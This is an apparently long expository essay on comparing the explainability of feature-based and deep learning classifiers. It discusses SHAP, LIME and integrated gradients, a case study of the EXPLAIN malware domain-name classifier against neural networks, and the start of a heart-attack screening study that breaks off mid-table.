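# Comparing the explainability of feature-based and deep learning classifiers: what a fair contrast requires

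## The two kinds of classifier and what it means to explain them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "high risk" or "low risk" for a patient. Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's numbers until its answers fit examples that people have labelled. There are two broad ways to do this, and a spam filter can illustrate both.

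In a feature-based classifier, engineers decide in advance what to measure in a message, such as the number of links or the share of letters in capitals. These measurements are called features. The algorithm receives only the features and learns how to combine them. In a deep learning classifier, engineers pass the raw text to a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable weights. During training, the network forms internal measurements that nobody specified and that mostly have no names.

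Feature-based classifiers have a reputation for being easier to explain, and this affects what organisations build. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Few studies have directly compared the two kinds of classifier at equal accuracy, with suitable explanations for each and with the people who would use those explanations.

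### Named features and readable rules

Calling feature-based classifiers explainable conflates two properties, and a classifier can have one without the other. A classifier has named features when its inputs are quantities that people defined and can talk about. It is a glass-box model when a person can read its exact decision rule from its fitted parts.

Some classifiers have both. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model for predicting whether someone released from jail will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

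$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[\text{example } i \text{ is misclassified}] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

where the size of the model $f$ is its number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

Suppose engineers train a random forest on the spam features, so that hundreds of decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) vote on the class. With 500 trees, each ten questions deep, one message goes through 5,000 questions before the vote, and the forest can have 512,000 end points. Although every question is about a named feature, such as the number of links, nobody can read the full rule. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts large random forests as black boxes, along with deep neural networks. The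 domain-name classifier in the next section is a forest of this sort.

Lipton argued early on that a big enough linear model, rule list or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also noted that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to get close to a deep network's accuracy. These features may mean little to anyone but the engineer, whereas the network works from words or pixels that readers recognise. Closing the accuracy gap can therefore reduce the linear model's advantage in explainability.

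Named features can also be hard to understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan because "character" was too low. They ask people to rate how well they understand each feature on a five-point scale, then favour the better-understood features when building a model. The ratings may overstate understanding because they record what people think they understand. Weights can mislead even when the feature is clear. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

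The opposite combination nearly exists too. Rudin describes an image network that compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and classifies by a weighted sum of the similarities. Nobody defined those parts in advance, but the network shows the user the same comparisons it uses to classify. Its learned similarity measure is still opaque, so it is only partly a glass box, but it shows that a classifier can learn from pixels and still have some readable structure.

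### What counts as an explanation, and as a good one

A built-in explanation comes from the model's own parts, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the path one case takes through a tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Random forests and neural networks both usually need post-hoc explanations, so the familiar contrast between "interpretable features" and "black-box networks" is often between two black boxes with different inputs.

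Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall ("messages with many links tend to count as spam"), while a local one describes a single decision ("this message counted as spam mainly because of its six links"). Many local explanations are attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input moved one prediction.

Several qualities can make an explanation good, and an explanation can have one without the others. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge believes that it shows how a risk score was produced.

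Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a user's measured performance on a real task. A useful explanation need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. A printout of all 512,000 end points of the forest, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but useless.

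Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from the model itself or from its explanation. Lipton's strict version requires a person to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Whether a single decision tree meets this standard depends on whether one counts all its end points or only the questions needed to classify one case. A tree ten questions deep may have 1,024 end points, but classifying any one case takes only ten answers. Researchers who want their models to meet the strict version have to enforce it, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) did by capping the depth of its trees.

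Of these qualities, faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because nobody has an independent record of the model's "reasoning" to check against. Researchers test it indirectly by deleting the words with the highest scores to see whether the prediction changes, or by checking that near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests can disprove faithfulness more easily than prove it, and that almost any method will fail somewhere, so they propose measuring faithfulness by degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results.

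### How SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients produce attributions

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $f(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ have known values. The attribution of feature $i$ is its average effect on that expectation over every order in which the features could become known:

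$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the distance from the average. Suppose a spam score is 0.5 per link plus 4 times the share of capitals, and the average message has two links and 10% capitals. A message with six links and 30% capitals then gets 2.0 for its links and 0.8 for its capitals.

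For most other models the exact sum takes a lot of computation, because 30 features already have over a billion subsets, so software estimates it. The "expected output" can also be defined in more than one way, and the choice matters when features are correlated. One version of SHAP averages over the unknown features as they occur together with the known ones, which can give a score to a feature that the model never uses. Another treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones, which can give the model combinations of values that never occur in reality.

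LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small model around one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps for text. The program makes thousands of copies of the message with random words removed and records the classifier's output for each. It gives a weight $\pi_x(z)$ to each copy $z$, larger for copies closer to the original message $x$. Then it looks for the linear model $g$, with at most a fixed number of words, that makes

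$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

as small as possible, where $z'$ lists which words are present. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. If the classifier bends sharply even close to $x$, no straight-line fit will be faithful, though one can at least measure how badly it fits.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The classifier relied on words like "Posting", which is part of the message header and appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no real connection with the task. The classifier was a support vector machine whose features were individual words. These named features did not prevent the shortcut, but they made it easy to recognise once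 a post-hoc method had highlighted it.

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks. The obvious approach would be to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. But a network's output may have levelled off at the input in question, which makes the gradient zero even for an input that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input $x$:

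$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Usually, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to compute them. The method needs a function with informative gradients, which a random forest lacks because its output changes in steps and is flat in between.

Sound methods can give different explanations of the same model. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first input, because that input limits the output. Shapley values split the change equally, because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Each method is the only one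 that satisfies a particular list of desirable properties, but the lists differ, so mathematical uniqueness does not settle the choice either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients and supply corrected ones.

### Three views on which kind to prefer

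Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, by which she means roughly glass-box models, though she allows the definition to vary by field. She finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple classifiers on structured data with meaningful features, once analysts have prepared the data properly. In her own work on failures of New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors brought much larger gains. She also argues that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set, and that a large set probably includes a simple model.

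Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original. A second model can also copy a black box's outputs while using different features. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since race correlates with both in the data, a copy could reproduce their predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant would hear a reason that the original model did not use. Rudin suggests a mandate against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, restates this position and adds that plausible explanations discourage people from looking for the simpler model.

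The "must be wrong" argument is strongest against a second model that approximates the whole of the first, and weaker against local explanations. The path one case takes through a large decision tree is short, yet it describes exactly how the tree classified that case. An exact Shapley value is likewise correct for a narrow question, but users may mistake it for the answer to a broader one. Rudin's suggestion to rename many such outputs "summaries of predictions" fits this reading.

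Newer theory supports her side in a different way. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down, in a precise sense, which functions the model could be. They prove that SHAP explanations of decision trees are informative only when the trees are shallow. Gradients are likewise informative only for functions with gentle slopes and little curvature. These results concern what an explanation guarantees across a whole class of functions. A particular trained model may be simpler than its class allows, but that would have to be shown. These results also count against large forests as much as against networks.

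Defenders of accurate black boxes reply that good post-hoc explanations suffice for many purposes. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, observe that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments. They cite an experiment in which radiologists using a black-box system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had highlighted images, partly because they overruled the system more often when it was wrong. They acknowledge other experiments in which explanations worsened the combined performance of people and AI. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues from scientific practice that simplified models give real understanding if researchers acknowledge the approximation and test it.

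Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, answer Rudin more directly. They argue that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models, and that even if a simple model exists, finding it may take impractically long. In image recognition and language, decades of work on hand-made features never matched the performance of learned ones. Post-hoc methods also vary in quality; some image heat-map methods passed a sanity check and others failed. Their best point is that Rudin's comparison is unfair, because she gives the interpretable model months of expert work on its features and the black box an off-the-shelf explanation, when experts could spend the same months studying the black box.

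Much of this dispute depends on what the explanation is for. An approximate highlight that improves the average decision is enough for a clinic that wants to miss fewer lesions, but that average is irrelevant to a defendant who wants to contest a score. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and cannot challenge the model's actual reasoning. It also argues that post-hoc explanations change erratically between similar cases and that no method can correct this. That last claim looks too strong, since Günther and colleagues show that gradient explanations become informative when the developer certifies them for a whole neighbourhood of cases.

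A third group declines to rank the two kinds of model in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". That makes it depend on the person and the task as well as the model. A nurse at a bedside has seconds and a scientist may have days, and an expert may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller one that leaves them out. On this view, "decision trees are interpretable" is a hypothesis that needs an experiment, and Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which to run one:

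| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers count the rules in a model |

The simpler levels of evaluation depend on the more demanding ones for their validity. The number of rules in a model is evidence of how well people understand it only if earlier experiments showed that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a claim match its evidence, so a paper that counted rules may claim that its model has fewer rules but should not claim that doctors will make better decisions with it. Asking people how well they understand a model is no substitute for testing their understanding.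 *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people, whether or not it is true.

The third view seems the right starting point for contrasting the two kinds of classifier, mainly because it makes the other two testable. Rudin's view, for example, may hold for one dataset and group of users but not for another.

### What a fair contrast has to settle

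A fair comparison first requires classifiers of matched accuracy, because otherwise one might be easier to explain only because it performs worse. Accuracy is matched when the difference in performance is shown to lie within a margin fixed before the test. This is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which a small test set will produce for almost any pair of models. The percentage of correct classifications can be a misleading measure of performance when one class is much larger than the other. If 990 of 1,000 messages are legitimate, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its macro-averaged F1 is only about 0.50. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, with every class counted equally. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of messages assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of messages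 in the class that the filter finds).

The explanations also have to be comparable. A list of global coefficients for one model can't be compared directly with a heat map of a single case for the other, because only the list describes a model's overall behavior. Shapley values and integrated gradients also measure different things, as the two-input example showed. If a study uses a different method for each model, it is hard to tell whether a difference in the explanations comes from the models or the methods. Using SHAP for both solves only part of the problem, because a score for "share of capitals" and a score for the seventh character of a message are not in the same units. Crook and colleagues' demand for equal development effort also applies here.

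Explanations of both kinds of classifier need to be tested for faithfulness, even when the explanation is built into the model. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a set of internal weights in language networks that researchers read as a ready-made explanation until experiments cast doubt on that reading. Even a linear model's coefficients give an incomplete account if a designer shows only the top five. Human judges cannot test faithfulness, because they judge whether an explanation is plausible.

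Testing usefulness does require people, ideally the analysts, doctors or officials who would work with the classifier, doing their own task with and without the explanation. The system with the random highlights would pass a usefulness test, so that test cannot replace the one for faithfulness.

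## Malicious domain names: building a feature-based classifier to match a neural network

A fair contrast needs two classifiers that perform about equally well, and for some tasks nobody has built a second classifier that matches the first. Until 2021, this was true of a network security task, identifying which malware family generated a suspicious domain name. Neural networks did this fairly well, but no feature-based classifier performed nearly as well.

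### Telling malware families apart by their domain names

Malware on an infected computer has to contact the attackers' server to receive orders. If it always used the same domain name, defenders could block that name. Many malware families therefore contain a domain generation algorithm, which turns a starting value (the seed) into a long list of random-looking names, such as mwkwhvkdpp.info. The attackers know the seed, so they can compute the list in advance and register a few of the names. The infected computer tries one name after another until it connects, so defenders would have to block the whole list.

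Most of these attempts fail because nobody has registered the name. The network operator can see the failed lookups, which often reveal an infection before the malware has received any commands. But typing errors, outdated software and antivirus programs also cause failed lookups, so a classifier has to separate harmless names from generated ones. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues, 2020) found that neural networks do this with about 99.9% accuracy for malware families they were trained on. Identifying the family is harder, but it tells the operator which malware to remove. DGArchive, a database of names from reverse-engineered algorithms, covered 92 families at the start of 2020.

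Some families generate such similar names that even a good classifier will confuse them. The Ramnit family generates names of 8 to 19 letters from a to y, followed by one of four endings, usually .com. Dircrypt generates names of 8 to 20 letters from a to z, followed by .com. If Dircrypt picks each letter with equal probability, 58% of its 14-letter names contain no z, so they also fit Ramnit's pattern.

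### Why the earlier baseline was too weak

Several studies had reported that neural networks beat feature-based classifiers at recognising generated names. Drichel and colleagues objected in 2020 that researchers had often built the feature-based side "with little effort". Others had prepared the data in a way that made some features useless, for example by cutting off the ending of each name, which several features depended on.

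The best feature-based classifier at the time was FANCI, a random forest with 21 features. Its designers had chosen the features to separate harmless names from generated ones, so Drichel's group declined to adapt it to the family task in 2020. Drichel, Faerber and Meyer (2021) then adapted it in five versions in *First Step Towards EXPLAINable DGA Multiclass Classification*. The best version reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.804 for the best network.

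If researchers had compared explanations from these two classifiers, analysts might have preferred the network's only because the network was usually right. The forest would have been wrong far more often, and a correct explanation of a wrong answer tends to look odd. The bias could also favour the forest, since a weaker model may have less to explain. FANCI's features can help to show that a name is malicious, but an analyst who asks why the classifier chose Ramnit over Dircrypt already knows that, so the features would have been irrelevant anyway.

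### Building EXPLAIN

Drichel, Faerber and Meyer built EXPLAIN, a feature-based classifier for the family task. They took up to 20,000 names per family from DGArchive and added 20,000 harmless failed lookups from RWTH Aachen University's network. They dropped two families with only five known names each, which left 90 families and the harmless class. They split every class evenly between two sets of about half a million names each. They made all their design decisions using the first set and kept the second for the final comparison.

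The separation matters because they tried many designs. When someone tests hundreds of variants on the same data, the best one wins partly because it happens to suit that data, so its score is too high unless it is measured on fresh data.

They started with 136 candidate features, some from earlier work and some devised by studying the names. Many count how often a particular letter appears. Others measure the longest run of consonants, describe the ending of the name, or apply statistical tests of randomness intended to help recognise the random-number generator behind a family.

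Three candidates carried no information about the family. To choose among the rest, the team used four selection methods:

- ReliefF and MultiSURF compare each name with its nearest neighbours. A feature scores well if it differs between similar names from different families.
- The other two methods train a forest, remove the least important feature, and repeat. One of them measures importance by how cleanly a feature's questions separate the families in the training data. The other shuffles a feature's values among the names and records how much the error rises.

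The shuffling method kept 28 of the 136 features. A forest that used only these 28 reached an F1 of 0.755 on the design data, compared with 0.728 for a forest that used all 136. The team also merged the four selections into a list of 76 features. Of these, 60 were new, so the existing features seem to have suited the task poorly.

Next they tuned the forests' settings, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth, by trying random combinations. If a fraction $p$ of all combinations is good enough, the chance that at least one of $n$ random trials finds one is

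$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The customary 60 trials give a 95% chance of finding a combination in the best 5%. The team ran 120, which gives the same chance of finding one in the best 2.5%. They did this for each pairing of three feature lists with two types of forest, for a total of 720 trials.

The most accurate type was one-versus-rest. It trains a separate forest to tell each class from all the others, then predicts the class whose forest gives the highest score.

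For the final comparison, the team used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the second dataset into five parts with the same mix of families, trained each classifier on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every part had been used for testing. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the 25 results.

The networks received careful treatment as well. The best of them, M-ResNet, reads a name character by character and has connections that let signals skip layers. The same research group had developed it in 2020 and had tried several depths. The team also tested a version of each network with class weights, which make mistakes on rare families more costly during training. The weight of class $i$ is

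$$C_i = \left(\frac{N}{n_i}\right)^{0.3},$$

where $N$ is the total number of names and $n_i$ the number in that class. With 500,000 names, a mistake on a family with 50 examples costs 15.8 units and one on a family with 10,000 examples costs 3.2. The weights improved every network, and the table shows the weighted versions.

| Classifier | Input | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANCI, best adaptation | FANCI's original features | 0.571 | 0.592 | 0.581 |
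| M-Endgame (recurrent network) | Characters | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.754 |
| EXPLAIN, small version | 28 features | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.766 |
| M-NYU (convolutional network) | Characters | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.780 |
| EXPLAIN, full version | 76 features | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.780 |
| M-ResNet (residual network) | Characters | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.810 |

EXPLAIN trails M-ResNet by 1.8 points, compared with 23 for FANCI, and scores higher than the other two networks. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) reports scores of 0.767 for EXPLAIN and 0.787 for M-ResNet after retraining both on data with 106 families, so the gap of about two points seems stable.

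Whether a two-point difference counts as equal depends on the margin allowed, and nobody had fixed one in advance. Drichel and colleagues use the word "competitive", which is fair, but a claim of matched accuracy would need a formal test like the one in the heart-attack study in the next section. They also point out that an infected computer usually looks up several generated names a day. An operator can therefore wait until several names point to the same family, which makes errors on single names less serious.

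### What the average hides

A small difference in macro-averaged F1 over 91 classes can come from large differences in a few of them. Only M-ResNet detects the families Redyms, Tempedrevetdd and Xshellghost. If EXPLAIN scores zero on all three, an average F1 of only 0.55 for M-ResNet on them would account for the entire 1.8-point gap, and the two classifiers could have the same average F1 on the other 88 classes.

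An operator whose network is infected with Redyms gets no benefit from that. The three families would also complicate a comparison of explanations, because EXPLAIN makes hardly any correct predictions on them to explain. Researchers could restrict the comparison to names that both classifiers get right, but this would exclude the names on which the neural network has learned something extra.

Drichel and Meyer found more such differences in 2023. EXPLAIN beat M-ResNet by over 10 points on four families and lost by a similarly large margin on four others. EXPLAIN also mostly confused the family Ud4 with Dmsniff, while M-ResNet scored 16 points higher. The two families generate identical names and are almost certainly the same algorithm under two labels. Drichel and Meyer wrote that M-ResNet was "just better at guessing", so no explanation could give a good reason for its advantage.

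### One name, two explanations

Drichel and colleagues list the feature values of two domain names. One is iee-security.org, a typo of ieee-security.org, and the other is mwkwhvkdpp.info, which comes from the Conficker family.

| Feature | iee-security.org | mwkwhvkdpp.info |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consonants | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Longest run of consonants | 2 | 10 |
| Entropy of the characters, in bits | 3.02 | 2.72 |
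| Number of syllables | 4 | 2 |
| Code for the first two characters | 10411 | 14379 |
| Sum computed from the ending | 67 | 80 |

The first two rows show the kind of features people mean when they call features explainable. The Conficker name has ten consonants in a row and nothing else before the dot, and it is easy to see why that looks suspicious.

The other rows are less helpful. Entropy measures how evenly a name spreads over different characters. The typing error scores higher than the random name, partly because it is longer and has room for more different characters, though many analysts would expect a random name to score higher than a real one. The syllable count is 2 for a name whose only vowels are in ".info". The code 14379 stands for "mw", which a reader could see more easily in the name itself.

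Even the consonants explain less than they seem to. They are good evidence that the name is not a typing error, but the classifier had to pick Conficker out of 90 families. If an algorithm picks ten letters at random from the whole alphabet, and y counts as a consonant, the chance that all ten are consonants is $(21/26)^{10}$, or about 12%, so many families will produce such names regularly. One of them, DNSchanger, also uses ten random letters, but its names always end in .com. The ending rules it out here, and EXPLAIN describes the ending with numbers like the 80 in the last row.

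These values are also only the forest's input, so they do not show which of the 76 features led it to choose Conficker. An analyst would need attributions for that, and some features overlap so much that the attributions would be hard to interpret. For mwkwhvkdpp.info, the length of the main part of the name, the length of everything before .info and the average length of the parts before .info are all 10. An attribution method could split the credit for the name's length among these three features.

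A character heatmap would colour each of the 15 characters by how far it pushed the network's prediction towards or away from Conficker. If ".info" stood out, the analyst would see at a glance that the ending mattered, which the number 80 does not show. But if all ten consonants were faintly coloured, the analyst could not tell whether the network had responded to the missing vowels, the length of the name or particular letters. A heatmap can only colour characters that are there, so it shows absence poorly. Drichel and Meyer had a related difficulty when their heatmaps kept highlighting dots. They suspected that the network was using the dots to measure a name's length and count its parts, and had to run separate experiments to check.

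For some predictions, neither kind of explanation may help. In 2020, Drichel and colleagues adjusted one of two algorithms so that both produced names of ten letters followed by .com. FANCI told the two algorithms' names apart with 50.2% accuracy, which is about chance, while a neural network reached 69.9%. The network had presumably picked up traces of the random-number generators, which people cannot see in the letters. EXPLAIN includes randomness tests for such traces, but an analyst would have to know what a "binary matrix rank test" is to understand the result.

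### Is EXPLAIN more explainable "by design"?

Drichel and colleagues write that EXPLAIN is more explainable "by design", because people can trace its predictions back to the features, whereas networks "only output a vector of probabilities". This argument compares the forest's inputs with the network's outputs. A random forest also outputs a probability for each class, and tracing that output to particular features requires a further method such as SHAP. The network's inputs, the characters of the domain name, are visible too. EXPLAIN's real advantage is that some of its inputs, such as the run of consonants, already correspond to concepts an analyst would use.

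The 2021 paper presents EXPLAIN's greater explainability as a result, but it doesn't measure explanations, so the claim was still a hypothesis. The paper describes EXPLAIN as a prerequisite for a comparative study and calls for that study as future work. It suggests comparing EXPLAIN with networks that use explanation methods such as LEMNA, which was designed for security classifiers. It also mentions the visual system in *Interpretable Visualizations of Deep Neural Networks for Domain Generation Algorithm Detection* (Becker, Drichel and colleagues, 2020), built to help designers understand their networks.

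Two years later, Drichel and Meyer took much of it back, writing that feature-based approaches often only seem inherently explainable. Their example was EXPLAIN, which predicts by a vote of 360 decision trees, up to 43 levels deep, over 76 features that include statistics people find hard to analyse. Classifying one name may take as many as 15,480 tests. If 360 is the size of each class's forest in the one-versus-rest design, the whole classifier has over 30,000 trees, but it is a black box at either size, even though its inputs are named.

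The 28-feature version is easier to defend than the 76-feature one. Its F1 is 1.7 points lower, but a list of reasons drawn from fewer features is easier to take in. Drichel and colleagues suggest this version for that purpose. However, the list still contains the code for the first two characters and all three overlapping measures of length, and the prediction still comes from a vote of many trees. Cutting much further would lower the score more sharply. The 11 features that all four selection methods agreed on reached only 0.645 on the design data, 11 points below the 28. Limiting the number and depth of the trees would improve readability more, but the team tuned those settings for accuracy.

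The better argument for EXPLAIN is that engineers can inspect and change its features. To find out why it missed Redyms, Drichel and Meyer looked at heatmaps of Redyms names that M-ResNet had classified correctly and saw that the hyphen mattered. EXPLAIN's code already contained a feature that counts hyphens, but the selection process had dropped it, probably because it helps with only a few families. Putting it back raised the F1 for Redyms by 53 points. Together, the hyphen feature and more detailed versions of the randomness tests raised EXPLAIN's overall score from 0.767 to 0.775. Drichel and Meyer published the edited model, so other engineers can see which features changed.

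A network would be hard to repair so directly, though engineers can change networks too. Drichel and Meyer gave M-ResNet the ending of each name as a separate category and then removed four of its eleven blocks without losing accuracy. The clue that led to EXPLAIN's repair came from an explanation of the network. The repair is good evidence that named features help developers. EXPLAIN is also meant for the security analysts who check individual alarms, but nobody has shown that it helps them.

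### Whether anyone has since run the comparison

No published study appears to have compared explanations of EXPLAIN, or of an equally strong feature-based classifier, with explanations of a network that reads raw names. *SHAP Interpretations of Tree and Neural Network DNS Classifiers* (Kostopoulos, Kalogeras and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It applied SHAP to a tree-based classifier and a neural network, which avoids using different explanation methods for different models. But the network was also given hand-made features, so it did not have to learn its own from the characters. Both classifiers also only separated harmless names from generated ones.

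Other studies examine only one of the two kinds of classifier. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning DGA Detectors from DNS Traffic Data*, used SHAP on feature-based detectors. Drichel and Meyer (2023) tested 20 explanation methods, all on the neural network. EXPLAIN's reputation, meanwhile, rests on its accuracy. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022) lists it among explainable systems and cites its classification results as support.

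Recent studies have focused on detection. In *Gravity Falls*, Wong and Hastings (2026) tested four detectors on domain names from fraudulent text messages. One of them, Exp0se, is close to a glass-box model because it relies on thresholds for entropy, consonant count and length. Both Exp0se and the neural detectors had trouble once the attackers switched from random letters to dictionary words.

In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) describe deep learning as the standard approach to detection and report that DGArchive now offers 151 families. They trained three existing neural detectors on names from a single year and tested them on later years. The share of generated names that the detectors missed rose sharply, sometimes within a year or two. EXPLAIN and M-ResNet have performed equally or almost equally well only on random splits of data that mix older and newer names. Classifiers with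 hand-made features and those with learned ones may lose accuracy at different rates, so anyone who runs the missing comparison should check that the two classifiers also perform equally well on names newer than their training data.

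## Heart-attack screening: testing whether accuracy is equal

EXPLAIN came within two points of the best network, but nobody had decided beforehand whether two points would count as equal. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, set a margin for equal accuracy in advance. They trained ten classifiers to identify people in a US health survey who had ever had a heart attack, then tested whether a glass-box model was as accurate as each of the other nine.

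The data came from 442,067 people in the 2022 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a national telephone survey. Of these, 25,108 (5.7%) reported a past heart attack. The classifiers used up to 39 answers per person, about things such as age, smoking and general health. The neural networks also received these answers, so they didn't have to learn features from raw input. The study therefore compares a glass-box model with black boxes that use the same named features, but its tests would work just as well for a network that reads raw data.

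### A glass-box model made of curves

The glass-box model was an explainable boosting machine. It computes the probability $p$ of a past heart attack from a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_i$ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid for two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. As an invented example, suppose the constant is −4.0 and a man of 72 gets 1.2 for his age, 0.4 for his sex, 1.0 for an earlier stroke and 0.1 for the combination of age and sex. If his other answers add nothing, the total is −1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. These numbers are an exact, built-in explanation of the prediction because the model uses nothing else to compute it.

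Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how the algorithm finds the curves. It fits a very small decision tree on one feature to the model's current errors, adds the tree to the model, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Since each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for age add up to one curve for age. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that improve the prediction together. It repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the curves. To classify someone, the finished model only looks up one value per curve or grid and adds them.

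An exact explanation can still be long. The main version of the heart-attack model had 37 features, which form 666 pairs, although the algorithm keeps only some of these pairs. The features also overlap: body-mass index is calculated from height and weight, which are features themselves, so the effect of obesity may be spread over three curves.

The competitors ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Three of them (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) add up many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones and can combine features freely. Two others, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained to work on tables in general. They take labelled rows as part of their input and classify new rows without further training. TabICL used all 265,240 training rows as input, and TabPFN used eight samples of 10,000 rows.

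Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with a past heart attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows seven of the ten classifiers. The models in the last column used 34 features, because the 2023 survey no longer included the other questions for everyone.

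| Classifier | All 39 features | 37 features | Tested on 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8378 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8395 |
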